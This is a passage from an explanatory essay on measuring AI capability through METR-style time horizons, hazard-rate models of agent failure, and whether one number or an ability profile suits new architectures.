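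Mertens and colleagues calculated that horizons were doubling every 2.7 months. They consider doubling time a poor measure of progress, because on a nearly flat curve even a trivial improvement makes it very short. They prefer to track success rates at a fixed task length. On 1.5-hour tasks, for example, the best models' success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

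### Why the two slopes differ

The very short tasks in METR's suite, which almost every recent model passes, seem to explain little of why its slope is steeper than the one Mertens and colleagues found in their own data. When they removed the shortest tasks from METR's data, the slope changed only from −1.08 to −0.99. Combining results from different models doesn't seem to explain much of the gap either, since few of the curves for individual models in their data were much steeper than the combined one.

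Errors in the reported times could also make the curve look flatter than it is. If people's estimates were mostly noise, tasks labelled as long would include many short ones. Mertens and colleagues calculated that the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap. METR's own check implies that its researchers' estimates are typically wrong by a factor of about two. Workers judging a short description online might do worse, especially since most of them gave the time after seeing the AI's answers, but their errors are probably not large enough to explain the gap.

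The type of task seems more important. In the computer and mathematical group, the average task took people 20 hours, but the model had to complete it in 700 words, too few for 20 hours of programming. A worker might spend most of that time finding out what a client wants, running tests or waiting for data, while the prompt already contained whatever the model needed. METR's agents have to work through every step until the program runs, so a long task gives them more to do.

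Mertens and colleagues mention a related limit, that their design leaves out work that involves opening files, using software or interacting repeatedly with other people. They also suggest that results may differ between software tasks with one right answer and the open-ended tasks they studied.

The two studies are therefore compatible. Human time can predict difficulty well when an AI system has to carry out most of the steps a person would, and poorly when it can produce the final document directly. A new architecture may change which steps a system can skip. If a system could take in a large codebase at once, for example, the hours a person spends reading it might add nothing to the difficulty.

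Nguyen and Fithian point out that a weak link between human time and difficulty for AI doesn't rule out measuring ability with a single number. Some tasks could still be consistently harder than others for every system, but testers would need a better way than human time to predict which ones.

### Whether difficulty has a unit of time

Adam Scholl doubts that hours can serve as a common unit for different kinds of difficulty, which he sees as a deeper problem than a poor fit on some benchmarks. In *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, he points out that Claude Shannon took about five years to develop information theory and Roald Amundsen about three to sail through the Northwest Passage. It makes little sense to say that Amundsen's feat was three fifths as hard. Digging a canal across Mexico by hand would be hard because of the physical energy required, while persuading a head of state to end a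 war would be hard because of the other person involved.

Scholl also proposes a sanity check based on people. They are the best-understood capable agents, so a good measure of agency should help describe how they differ from one another. But it is hard to see what it would mean to explain Isaac Newton's achievements by saying that he had a long time horizon.

METR's rules exclude some of these examples. Many people can share the work of building a canal, so it would not count as one long task. And if eight-hour programming tasks are reliably harder for AI than one-hour ones, the scale works for programming, even if it fails for polar exploration and can't compare Shannon with Amundsen. Scholl replies that programming is itself very mixed, ranging from making a web page to inventing a new type of neural network, and that progress at the first may reveal little about the second.

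One commenter on the essay rejected the sanity check because AI and human minds may have different limits. Working memory, for example, is an important limit on human thought, but among aliens with vastly more of it, differences in working memory would hardly affect what they could do. A measure could therefore be good for AI and bad for people. By the same reasoning, a measure that is good for language models could be bad for a new architecture that succeeds them.

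Another commenter compared METR's trend to scaling laws, the observed pattern by which a language model's prediction errors shrink as developers use more computing power. Researchers found those laws useful without being able to derive them from first principles. Scholl broadly agreed but thought the evidence for scaling laws was stronger. The case for horizons is also mainly empirical. We know that human time tracks difficulty on METR's suite from tests on language models, not from a reason why every kind of mind must find longer tasks harder. Human time is therefore a reasonable tool for measuring the next language model, but it is untested on systems of another design.

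### Why ten-minute work wasn't automated

In 2025, when the best models had a horizon of about an hour on METR's tasks, the research organisation Epoch AI asked why people still did so much work that takes less than an hour. Most emails take less time than that to write, and AI could already write a plausible one faster than any person. If the horizon applied to work in general, AI should have been able to do most ten-minute jobs.

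Epoch AI's first explanation was that horizons apply only to particular domains. At the time, the best agent completed a little over 40% of OSWorld's tasks, which took people about two minutes, but AI could find facts in texts that would take a person days to read. Tamay Besiroglu, a researcher, had made the same point with chess. If someone had used chess to measure horizons in the early 1990s, computers would have appeared able to do hours or days of human work, and today's engines would have horizons of decades. The calculation relies on a speculative conversion from chess ratings to time, but it shows how misleading a specialist system's long horizon in one domain could be.

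Epoch AI's second explanation was that horizons are much shorter at the success rates that real work often requires. The third was that real tasks are closely connected to one another. To answer an email about a job, an AI system would need to know whether the recipient wanted the job, their schedule, and what they had discussed with the sender last week.

Kwa, a main author of METR's original study, addressed many of these criticisms in a January 2026 note for METR. Kwa agrees that horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of only about two minutes at making coffee in the real world. Kwa also accepts that the method doesn't work for every set of tasks, and still doesn't know why price failed to predict success on SWE-Lancer. Kwa adds that people can't necessarily hand over every task shorter than a model's horizon, since some are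 worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

The note also raises the possibility of selection bias. METR mostly builds tasks that current models can't do but might manage in a year or two. Its staff try to make the tasks equally fair to people and AI, but they judge what AI will soon be able to do from their experience with language models. A suite built this way could unintentionally be a poor fit for another architecture.

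Kwa still defends a narrower claim than many readers assume. The method turns benchmark results into an intuitive comparison with people, and horizons that span several orders of magnitude are enough to estimate how fast AI is improving on software and research tasks, even if each horizon is imprecise. This is a good defence of a trend built from many language models over several years. But the first system of a new kind would have no such trend, so testers would have to judge it from a single horizon.

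## Why longer tasks fail more often, and whether that depends on architecture

Language models fail more often on tasks that take people longer, at least on METR's software suite. Whether a new architecture would do the same depends on the cause. The pattern should carry over if longer tasks give any worker more chances to make a mistake, but it might not if it comes from how language models process text or learn.

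### A constant chance of failure

The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest explanation. Each minute of human time carries the same chance of failure, however much of the task the system has already done. Statisticians call the chance of failing in the next moment the hazard rate, so this is a constant-hazard model. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, and a system's 50% horizon is its half-life. If *t* is a task's human time and *T* is the system's 50% horizon:

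success rate = 2^(−*t*/*T*)

Doubling a task's length squares the success rate. A system with a two-hour horizon passes 50% of two-hour tasks, 25% of four-hour tasks and 6% of eight-hour tasks. This is also why a system that can do a day's work can't necessarily do two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of success each day, it gets through both days only a quarter of the time.

Setting the success rate to 0.8 and taking base-2 logarithms gives *t*/*T* = log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.32, so the 80% horizon is about 0.32*T*. When *T* is 120 minutes, it is about 39 minutes. The logistic curve in the earlier worked example had the same 50% horizon but an 80% horizon of only 24 minutes.

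The model makes sense if a task is a chain of steps and failing any step fails the whole task. Ord drew the model's curve over METR's results for six AI models and judged that it fitted about as well as the logistic curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, the curve predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR had measured 15. Ord called the evidence merely suggestive and asked for a formal test.

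### Ord's correction

Hamilton (2026) carried out such a test in January using the Weibull curve, which adds a number, κ (kappa), for how the hazard changes as the task goes on. Written in terms of the 50% horizon, the curve is:

success rate = 2^(−(*t*/*T*)^κ)

The hazard is constant when κ is 1 and falls over time when κ is below 1, so in the second case a system that gets through the first hour without failing is less likely to fail in the next. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model and for METR's human baseliners. The best models were between 0.6 and 0.9, and the baseliners were at about 0.37.

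In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February), Ord accepted the result and withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis. The table shows how much the choice of curve matters for a system with a two-hour horizon.

| Human time | Constant hazard | Logistic, slope 0.6 | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | Weibull, κ = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99% | 98% | 96% | 89% |
| 15 minutes | 92% | 86% | 82% | 73% |
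| 1 hour | 71% | 65% | 63% | 58% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 6% | 23% | 20% | 31% |
| 24 hours | 0.02% | 10% | 5% | 18% |

The logistic and Weibull curves fitted METR's data about equally well. Hamilton found that the logistic curve fitted better for seven of 14 language models and the Weibull curve for the other seven. The two curves nearly agree in the middle but differ greatly at the ends. Ord points out that the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the logistic figure, and that the data don't show which is right.

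Newer models fit the constant-hazard prediction less well. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, but for the ten strongest models in METR's January 2026 data, the fitted slopes imply ratios between about 0.10 and 0.25.

### Why the curve can't reveal the cause

Success rates across many tasks can show a falling hazard even if the hazard doesn't fall within any task, so this pattern doesn't necessarily mean that AI agents settle into a task. Suppose a system's hazard is constant within every task, with a half-life of 30 minutes on half of all tasks and 8 hours on the other half. It passes 58% of one-hour tasks and 45% of two-hour tasks. So 42% of attempts seem to fail in the first hour, and only 23% of the rest in the second. The hazard appears to decline because most of the attempts that survive the first hour are at the easier tasks.

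Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the original paper. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proved that any logistic horizon curve as shallow as those of most current models could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard, or equally from tasks whose hazards rise. Ord's correction therefore went further than the data allowed, because the curve rules out a single constant hazard shared by all tasks but not a constant hazard within each task.

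Repeated runs can help show whether the hazard changes during a task. If it stays constant, passing a one-hour task twice is as likely as passing a two-hour task with the same hazard once, because both require surviving two hours of that hazard. This holds for easy and hard tasks alike, so it also holds for the average across them. If the hazard rises during a task, the second hour is riskier than the first, so passing a one-hour task twice is as likely as passing a task of some length under two hours once. If the hazard falls, the matching length is over two hours.

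Zhao applied this test to METR's data, using pairs of runs started at different times so that a shared technical fault wouldn't make them agree. For GPT-5, passing a one-hour task twice was about as likely as passing a 74-minute task once, with an interval from 65 to 87 minutes. The five strongest models in the first data release all had intervals entirely below two hours, which suggests that their hazards rise. In Zhao's main analyses, no model had an interval entirely above two hours.

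The result is less secure in the January 2026 data. When Zhao used all pairs of runs, nine of the ten strongest models had intervals below two hours, but none did when he kept only the tasks with measured human times. The test also assumes that a one-hour task resembles the first hour of a two-hour task. METR never observes the same task at two lengths, so its data can't confirm this. The hazard might be constant in the system's own terms while difficulty grows faster than human time, so that a two-hour bug is more than twice as hard as a one-hour bug.

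### Do people fail more slowly?

Ord noticed in 2025 that the success rate of METR's human baseliners seemed to fall more slowly with task length than that of AI models. The baseliners succeeded at about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours. A constant hazard predicts 6% success at 12 hours, but the baseliners were still above 20%. Hamilton's κ of 0.37 would give about 22%.

In an update that included newer models, Hamilton found that GPT-5 and Claude Opus had roughly caught up with people on the overall rate of failure but not on κ. Hamilton attributes the remaining gap to people being better at correcting their errors. This is plausible, since a person who understands a job well enough to get through the first few minutes can often work around later problems.

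The comparison has serious weaknesses, however. Each AI curve describes one system, while the human curve combines many people. If some baseliners were much better than others, their combined success rate would fall slowly even if each had a constant hazard. METR's payment scheme may also have flattened the curve. According to Kwa and colleagues, it gave contractors a reason to guess quickly or give up early and move on to tasks they expected to pay more. Quitting early lowers the success rate on short tasks as well as long ones. Testers also can't run Zhao's test on a person, because the person would remember the first attempt.

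If the difference is real, people's success and language models' success fall at different rates as tasks get longer, even on the same tasks. There would then be no reason to expect a new architecture to match either.

### More things to know how to do

In the constant-hazard model, failure is a matter of chance, with the same risk in every minute of a task. But longer tasks may also fail more often because they contain more distinct subtasks, and the system must know how to do each one. Suppose a system can't do 2% of the subtasks that come up in software work. The chance that it can do every subtask in a task with n subtasks is 0.98^n, which falls to 50% at about 34 subtasks. If each subtask takes a person three and a half minutes, the system has a 50% time horizon of about two hours.

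This produces the same curve as bad luck, but a system that fails by bad luck may succeed on the next run, while one that doesn't know how to do a necessary subtask will fail every time. As the earlier GPT-5 example showed, a model near its horizon tends to pass some tasks on every run and fail others on every run. Much of the failure therefore seems to depend on what each task requires. Zhao's results also fit this account, because the more consistently a system passes or fails each task, the closer the matching length comes to one hour.

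Human time only roughly tracks the number of subtasks. METR's staff watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. They also spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things they had once known, such as how to forward a network port. A language model may do these things with almost no risk of failure. Some long tasks use the same few skills repeatedly, so extra hours add few new requirements.

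Any system with gaps in its knowledge would face this problem, but how its success rate changed with task length would depend on where the gaps were. If they were scattered across all kinds of work, longer tasks would be more likely to involve one. But a system that could do everything except read diagrams would fail every task with an essential diagram and pass the rest, so length would matter only if longer tasks were more likely to need one.

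### Failing with nothing to know or plan

To separate these causes, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, built a task that requires almost no knowledge or planning. They gave language models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Every step was equally hard, so the researchers could lengthen the task without changing anything else.

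Nearly all the models got the first step right, but within 15 turns even the best model in the first experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts. Accuracy on each turn also declined as the task went on, so the hazard rose *within* a task.

Sinha and colleagues then edited the record of earlier turns that each model could see. When they corrected every past answer, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100, so the length of the record wasn't a problem for them. When the researchers planted wrong answers, accuracy at turn 100 fell, and larger models were no less affected. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a record full of errors may be another error.

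Reasoning before answering removed the effect. Qwen3 models trained to reason first were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when none was. Reasoning also let models do many more steps in one turn. Even the largest models tested couldn't reliably add more than six numbers without it, but with it GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432.

The experiment also shows that small improvements in per-step accuracy can greatly lengthen horizons. A system that never repairs a mistake has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps if it gets each step right 99% of the time, and 693 steps if it gets each right 99.9% of the time.

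This task is artificial, and an ordinary program could do it perfectly. Sinha and colleagues note that older, rule-based AI planning programs carry out a fully specified plan without trouble. They present their results as observations about current language models, not as inherent properties of the transformer design. In real work, agents can also notice and undo mistakes, which the experiment didn't count.

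### Causes in the way language models work and learn

A language model can attend to only a limited amount of text at once, called its context. GPT-2's context was too short for METR's agent software, so METR gave the model a score of zero on every task outside the suite of very short ones. Modern agents can work past the limit when the surrounding software summarises earlier work, but a summary may omit something that matters later.

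*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,547 papers on agents that do long tasks. It distinguishes between the number of steps in a task, the amount of text a model can attend to, and whether the system remembers anything afterwards. A system can be strong on one of these and weak on another. The survey also reports that the surrounding software, rather than the model, often determines how long a task an agent can finish. A new architecture with a lasting memory might have no context limit but could have trouble finding the right memory or discarding a wrong one.

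Training text may be another cause. Short pieces of work are common in it, but long projects usually appear only as finished products, without the weeks of false starts. A model therefore trains on many examples of how to fix a bug and few of how to recover a project that is going badly. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because long projects would probably be harder even for a system trained on thousands of them.

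Developers also train models by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can score. The model attempts a task, and a pass makes the actions that led to it more likely in future. A pass or fail gives quite a lot of information about each action in a five-action attempt, but very little in a 5,000-action attempt, and a model that never passes has nothing to learn from. Chen and colleagues found this problem throughout the research they surveyed, along with many attempts to solve it by scoring the intermediate steps. Atari agents had the same difficulty with Skiing, so the problem isn't specific to language models.

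Within a single family of models, the causes of failure have already changed. Kwa and colleagues examined 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 model from late 2023 and 32 by OpenAI's later o1. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of its failed runs, while o1 did so in two. Half of o1's failures came from abandoning the task too early, compared with about a quarter of GPT-4's. The samples are small and o1 was failing at harder tasks, but both models succeeded less often on longer tasks, even though they failed for different reasons.

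### Three imagined systems

Suppose testers gave METR's kind of test to three systems with different weaknesses. One learns slowly at first but keeps what it learns. Another plans without errors but lacks general knowledge. The third corrects every mistake it makes. The table compares invented success rates for them with those of a language model that has a two-hour horizon.

| Human time | Language model | Slow learner | Perfect planner | Perfect corrector |
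|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 90% | 70% | 60% | 95% |
| 1 hour | 65% | 69% | 60% | 95% |
| 8 hours | 23% | 65% | 60% | 95% |
| 40 hours | 7% | 47% | 60% | 0% |

The slow learner fails 30% of the time in the first ten minutes, while it is still working out how the tools behave. After that, its chance of failing is only 1% per hour. Its 50% horizon is about 34 hours, but its 80% horizon is six minutes. A language model with the same 50% horizon would be far better at short jobs. The result would also depend on how testers handled the slow learner's memory. If it remembered METR's first run on a task, later runs would be much easier. Erasing its memory between runs would make the attempts comparable but hide its main strength.

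The perfect planner passes tasks of any length if the instructions contain everything it needs. It fails the rest, including the three-second question about which of four files is a shell script, because it doesn't know what the file endings mean. In the table, 60% of tasks at every length are self-contained, so its success curve stays flat at 60% and never falls to 50%. If the share were 40%, the curve would always be below 50% and the planner would have no 50% horizon. A modest change in the choice of tasks would therefore move it from having no horizon to having an infinite one. Longer tasks seem likely to need more outside facts, in which case its curve would fall because of gaps in its knowledge rather than slips.

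The perfect corrector still fails the 5% of tasks that it doesn't know how to do. On the others, it can fix any mistake with extra work, so its success rate stays level until the task needs more effort than the testers allow, here at about 20 hours of human work, and then drops to zero. The logistic curve would fit this sudden drop badly, and the horizon would mostly reflect the testers' budget. Some mistakes, such as sending a payment to the wrong account, can't be fixed with extra work. Kwa and colleagues say that very few tasks in METR's suite punish a single mistake, so the suite would also make this system look more capable than it is.

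### Which causes would carry over

Some of these causes affect any agent that works through steps in sequence. If each step carries some chance of an error that the agent never repairs, the agent will fail more often on tasks with more steps, whether it is a person, a language model or something new. Longer tasks also usually expose more of the gaps in an agent's knowledge. METR's description of the horizon as an amount of *serial* human labour fits this pattern well.

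But if these general causes are right, failure depends on the steps the agent itself takes and on its own gaps. Human time is only a proxy for both, and a poor one when the agent can skip steps that take a person hours.

A new design could remove the other causes. A change in training removed self-conditioning from the Qwen3 models without a new architecture. A different kind of memory could remove the context limit, and more frequent feedback during training could help a system learn from long attempts. A new architecture would probably still fail more often on longer tasks, but neither Ord's model nor the language models' curves can predict how steeply its success rate would fall.

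### An experiment to separate the causes

Zhao argues that more of the current kind of horizon data can't settle the question, and that testers need to observe the same task at several lengths. They could, for example, design a series of changes to one program, each building on the last, with checks after one, two, four and eight hours of human work. Shuffling the order of the changes between versions would keep the later ones from always being harder. People would also have to do the series, so that every check had a measured human time.

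Each system would make many attempts from the beginning, some from halfway through with correct work already in place, and others from halfway with a mistake planted in that work. If failure is a constant risk, the system should fail at scattered points, and starting halfway should not make it less likely to fail in the next hour. If it lacks some knowledge, most attempts should stop at the same change, and a hint should get them past it. If a long record of its own work is the problem, a fresh start halfway should help. The planted mistakes would show whether the system repairs errors, ignores them or adds to them.

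Running the experiment on language models alone would help explain their curve, but testers would have to include at least one very different system that can do the same work to learn whether the cause depends on architecture. If both systems failed more often as the series went on, even after fresh starts and hints, the cause would probably be general. If only the language models did, human time would have been measuring a weakness specific to language models.

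## When two systems have different strengths: one number or several

Even if the experiment showed that longer tasks are harder for every kind of system, a single time horizon could still be misleading, because a test suite contains several kinds of work and a system may be far better at some than at others. Language models that are good at one kind of work are usually good at the rest, so one number describes them fairly well, but a new architecture might not follow this pattern.

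### The same horizon from opposite strengths

A hypothetical suite has two kinds of task, writing new programs and repairing old ones. System Y has a 50% horizon of two hours on both. System X has a horizon of 16 hours on new programs but 15 minutes on repairs. For both systems and both kinds of task, each doubling of human time lowers the log-odds of success by 0.6. The table gives each system's success rates when half the tasks at every length are new programs and half are repairs.

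| Human time | X, new programs | X, repairs | X, whole suite | Y, whole suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 97% | 50% | 74% | 86% |
| 2 hours | 86% | 14% | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 3% | 26% | 14% |

On tasks that take a person two hours, X succeeds at 86% of the programs and 14% of the repairs. These rates average 50%, so X and Y have the same horizon. But X can write half of the programs that take a person two working days, and it fails about three quarters of the repairs that take an hour.

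The tie depends on the even mix. If new programs make up 80% of the suite, X's 50% horizon is about 9.3 hours. At that length it passes 61.5% of new programs and 4% of repairs, so its overall pass rate is 0.8 × 61.5% + 0.2 × 4% = 50%. The next table shows the same calculation for other mixes and for the 80% horizon.

| Share of new programs | X's 50% horizon | X's 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26 minutes | 4 minutes |
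| 50% | 2 hours | 9 minutes |
| 80% | 9.3 hours | 47 minutes |

Y's 50% horizon is 2 hours and 24 minutes whatever the mix of tasks. X's is nearly five times as long as Y's in one suite and just over a fifth as long in another, though neither system has changed. Which system ranks higher therefore depends on the choice of tasks.

With an even mix, X's 80% horizon is about a fourteenth of its 50% horizon, while Y's is a fifth. X's overall curve is flatter because X starts to fail on short repairs but still succeeds on long new programs. Near two hours, its log-odds of success fall by only about 0.29 per doubling of task length. If a new system's curve is much flatter than other systems' curves, testers should check whether they are averaging two very different records.

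A flat curve isn't a dependable warning, because failures on trivial tasks also flatten a curve. The warning can also be absent. When repairs make up 80% of the suite, X's 80% horizon is about a sixth of its 50% horizon, which is close to the usual ratio for language models, so its curve would not look unusual. Testers would also remove the warning if they gave every system's curve the same slope, the method that predicted best in METR's comparison. With an even mix of task types, X and Y would then both appear to have an 80% horizon of 24 minutes.

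METR's original suite had a similar weakness. For much of 2025 the leading models had horizons between one and four hours, and *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks were that long. Most tasks of about that length were cybersecurity contests or machine learning work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed roughly 60% of the tasks that took one to two hours and none of those that took two to four. The longer group had only six tasks, mostly cybersecurity contests, and the post suggests that Anthropic may have avoided training the model on such a dangerous skill. If so, the model's 59-minute horizon partly reflected Anthropic's safety policy. A developer that trained heavily on the same contests could have raised its model's horizon without making the model better at other long tasks.

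*Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence* criticises METR's time horizon for combining the ability to keep going with coding skill and technical knowledge. METR's short tasks, such as searching the web, need little special knowledge, while its long ones often need expertise in machine learning. A METR employee, replying to *How to game the METR plot* in a personal capacity, defended the single number for the models METR has tested, saying that they find longer tasks harder consistently enough for it to be a reasonable summary.

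### Why one number suits language models

Psychologists have long found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, from general knowledge to reaction time. They call the shared part of performance the general factor, and IQ scores estimate it. Gregory Lewis notes in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that language models show much the same pattern across benchmarks. When Ho and colleagues gave each model a single capability number, their formula accounted for about 86% of the variation in scores. Some of that is because certain benchmarks are hard for every model, but the single number per model still explains much of the variation.

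The likely reason is that these models have so much in common. Most are transformers, and their developers train them on overlapping collections of text, then reward them for solving similar programming and mathematics problems. Larger training runs also tend to improve many skills together, which alone can produce strong correlations between largely unrelated skills. In a primary school, children with bigger feet tend to know more words because feet and vocabulary both grow with age, but foot size is little use for estimating an adult's vocabulary.

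The common factor does not explain all the differences in performance, even among language models. Lewis mentions a split between vision and coding. Nguyen and Fithian had to adjust their model for agreement between repeated runs. This agreement also suggests that a particular system may be unusually good or bad at a particular task.

More basically, statistics can separate two abilities only if some of the systems tested have them in different proportions. If every language model were about as good at repairing programs as at writing them, the data would show a single programming ability, and X would be the first evidence that there were two. A good fit to 26 or even 200 language models therefore can't show that one number is enough for the next architecture.

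Lewis similarly argues that if language models took IQ tests, or people took AI benchmarks, a general factor would still appear, but it would be weaker. Human brains resemble one another, and so do language models, so researchers can fit one line to the abilities of each group. The two lines are only loosely related, which is why AI's abilities look so uneven to us. Human abilities might look just as uneven to a bat scientist, who would see excellent vision and terrible sonar. The Tiny Recursive Model, which solves grid puzzles but can't read instructions, is already far from both lines.

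### Does capability have a vertical axis?

Lewis also argues more broadly that no chart of AI progress has a vertical axis that measures capability. Using such a chart to claim that progress is speeding up requires a scale on which equal steps are equal amounts of capability. Claiming that one model is twice as capable as another also requires a true zero. The Celsius scale doesn't have one, so two degrees Celsius isn't twice as hot as one.

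The next premise is that two links connect a measurement to what people care about. A mathematics test has to measure skill at answering its questions, and that skill has to reflect being good at mathematics. Loose links are enough for ranking, because someone who scores 6 out of 10 is probably better than someone who scores 4. But it would be silly to conclude that the first person is 50% better, because the size of a difference in scores matches the size of the difference in ability only if both links are almost exact. A footballer's sprint speed is easy to measure, but a player who runs 10% faster isn't 10% better at football.

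Lewis then goes through the available measures and finds none with both links tight enough.

| Measure | What an equal step represents | Why capability may not rise equally |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | The same number of extra questions answered | The next questions may be much harder or matter much more |
| Rating from direct contests | The same multiple of the odds of winning | Outside games, beating others is only loosely related to how much better one is |
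| Epoch Capabilities Index | The same movement along an assumed curve | Other curves fit the scores about as well |
| Prediction loss | The same reduction in average surprise | Predicting text twice as well doesn't make a model twice as able |
| Time horizon | The same number of extra minutes of human work | Human time may rise exponentially with difficulty |

Treating capability as proportional to the time horizon gives the oddest result. In the figures Lewis uses, Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has one of 719, so that one update would have added more capability than all earlier work on AI combined. The exponential growth might instead come from how steeply the time people need rises with difficulty. Reciting the times tables takes most adults seconds, while a doctoral exam question in mathematics might take the same adult weeks of study. If each step up in difficulty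 multiplies the time people need, a model that improves by equal steps will have an exponentially growing horizon. On METR's suite, each extra six percentage points of total score corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon.

One reply is to count doublings instead of minutes, as METR's charts often do. The step from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 is then 1.3 doublings, which is large but not absurd. Lewis agrees that the numbers work either way but considers the choice a matter of interpretation. The data don't show whether capability is proportional to the minutes or to the doublings.

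One commenter replied that temperature was difficult to measure too. Thermometers based on different physical effects can each look regular and still agree only at the two points where their makers calibrated them to match. Scientists dealt with this by building models that predicted useful outcomes and repeatedly checking where the models failed. Lewis hopes AI measurement will develop in the same way, but notes that it has few fixed points like the freezing and boiling of water.

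Another commenter said that nearly everyone who works on these metrics already agrees with Lewis. That may be true of the specialists, but other people still conclude from their charts that AI is accelerating or has stalled. Lewis recommends narrower questions with concrete indicators, such as the number of security incidents, and considers economic figures the least bad summary of AI as a whole. Economic figures can also mislead. The same commenter calculated that if Anthropic's revenue growth continued, its revenue would equal the output of the rest of the world economy within about three years.

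Lewis's case against equal steps is persuasive, but someone choosing between two architectures mainly needs to know which is better, and a correct ranking is enough for that. Lewis accepts that the ranking usually holds, because language models that score better on one test generally score better on others. X and Y don't follow this pattern. Lewis may therefore understate the problem for a new architecture, whose rank could depend on the choice of tasks as much as the size of its lead does.

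### Rating what each task demands

The simplest remedy is to report a separate horizon for each kind of work. X's results would be 16 hours for one kind and 15 minutes for the other, and the mix of tasks would no longer affect them. METR has found that language models' horizons differ greatly between domains. But testers have to decide which tasks belong together, and if they have seen only language models, they may group two kinds of task on which a new system would have very different horizons.

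Another approach is to describe each task by the abilities it requires. *AI Evaluation*, a 2014 survey, contains an early discussion of this approach. Tasks are measuring instruments, and abilities are the qualities researchers infer from them. One difficulty, according to the survey, is that a tester who sets out to measure an ability no longer has a clearly defined task.

Zhou and colleagues (2025) developed this idea in detail in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, writing 18 rubrics for features such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning, knowledge of natural science and understanding other minds. *Scales++* (2025), which uses the same method, describes how the language model GPT-4o rates every test question from 0 to 5 on each rubric, according to how much that ability contributes to success. A question about the path of a thrown ball might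 get 3 for quantitative reasoning, 2 for natural science and 0 for understanding other minds.

Zhou and colleagues then compare the ratings with a system's passes and failures to find how much of each demand it can handle. The result is a profile instead of a single score. They also use the ratings to predict whether a system will succeed on unseen questions, including those from new benchmarks.

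This has an advantage over item response theory, in which a question's difficulty depends on who took the test. Here the demands come from the question's content, so a new architecture's results wouldn't alter them. X might be strong in the abilities needed to write programs and weak in those needed to repair them, and its profile would stay roughly the same if the mix of tasks changed. A company could compare the profile with the demands of its own jobs without needing to know which system was better overall.

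A profile needs much more data, however. METR's original suite had only 14 tasks that took one to four hours, which is fewer than one for each of the 18 rubrics. The rubrics also cover only the demands that people thought of. A list of knowledge and reasoning skills would not predict that agents have trouble with the drifting advertisement in *OSWorld 2.0*. And a language model rates what each question requires, so its ratings could be wrong for a system that solves the question in another way.

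Researchers could test these predictions by fitting a profile to half of a new system's results and using it to predict the other half. If the predictions were much less accurate than they are for language models, the 18 scales would be missing something important about that system. A single horizon can be checked in the same way, but when its predictions fail, testers have less idea where to look for the cause.

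### A definition built on human abilities

Other researchers have taken their list of abilities from psychology. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at them. To measure this, the paper uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of tests on people. They looked for groups of tests on which the same people did well. The theory arranges the resulting abilities in three levels, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow skills at the bottom.

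The definition has ten components, and each contributes up to 10% of an AGI score:

- general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory, long-term memory storage and long-term memory retrieval
- visual processing, auditory processing and speed

Hendrycks and colleagues adapted human tests for each component. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories.

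The separate scores are more useful than the total. A new architecture that remembered everything it did but read poorly could also score 57%, with nearly the opposite strengths to GPT-5's. Equal weights avoid favouring any component, but choosing them is still a judgement about how much each one matters. A company that needs an assistant for a year-long project might care more about memory than mathematics, and no amount of mathematical skill would make up for a zero in memory. The 10% limit on each component also hides superhuman strengths. A system that proves famous conjectures scores no higher in mathematics than one that just matches an educated adult.

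The categories may not suit a machine. They describe how people differ, so they leave out whatever all people have in common. Nearly everyone can recognise a face or remember what happened this morning, so these abilities may hardly appear in the statistics, although a machine could lack them. People's abilities also occur together in ways that a machine's may not. For example, GPT-5 is excellent at mathematics but cannot store new memories, an inability that in a person would mean a serious brain injury.

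The ten components also cover only part of the theory. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad human abilities from the psychological literature. The definition omits smell, touch and several abilities that involve movement because it is about digital systems. A robot with an unfamiliar design might have most of its strengths in these omitted abilities.

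*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) examines competing definitions of AGI and concludes that the theory's success with people doesn't show whether it works for machines. The adapted tests may not measure the same quality in a machine, and a score may not mean the same thing for different architectures. Human categories can still be a useful checklist, which would quickly show, for example, that a system has no lasting memory. But full marks would be weaker evidence for a machine than for a person, as with other scores based on people.

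### The Epoch Capabilities Index

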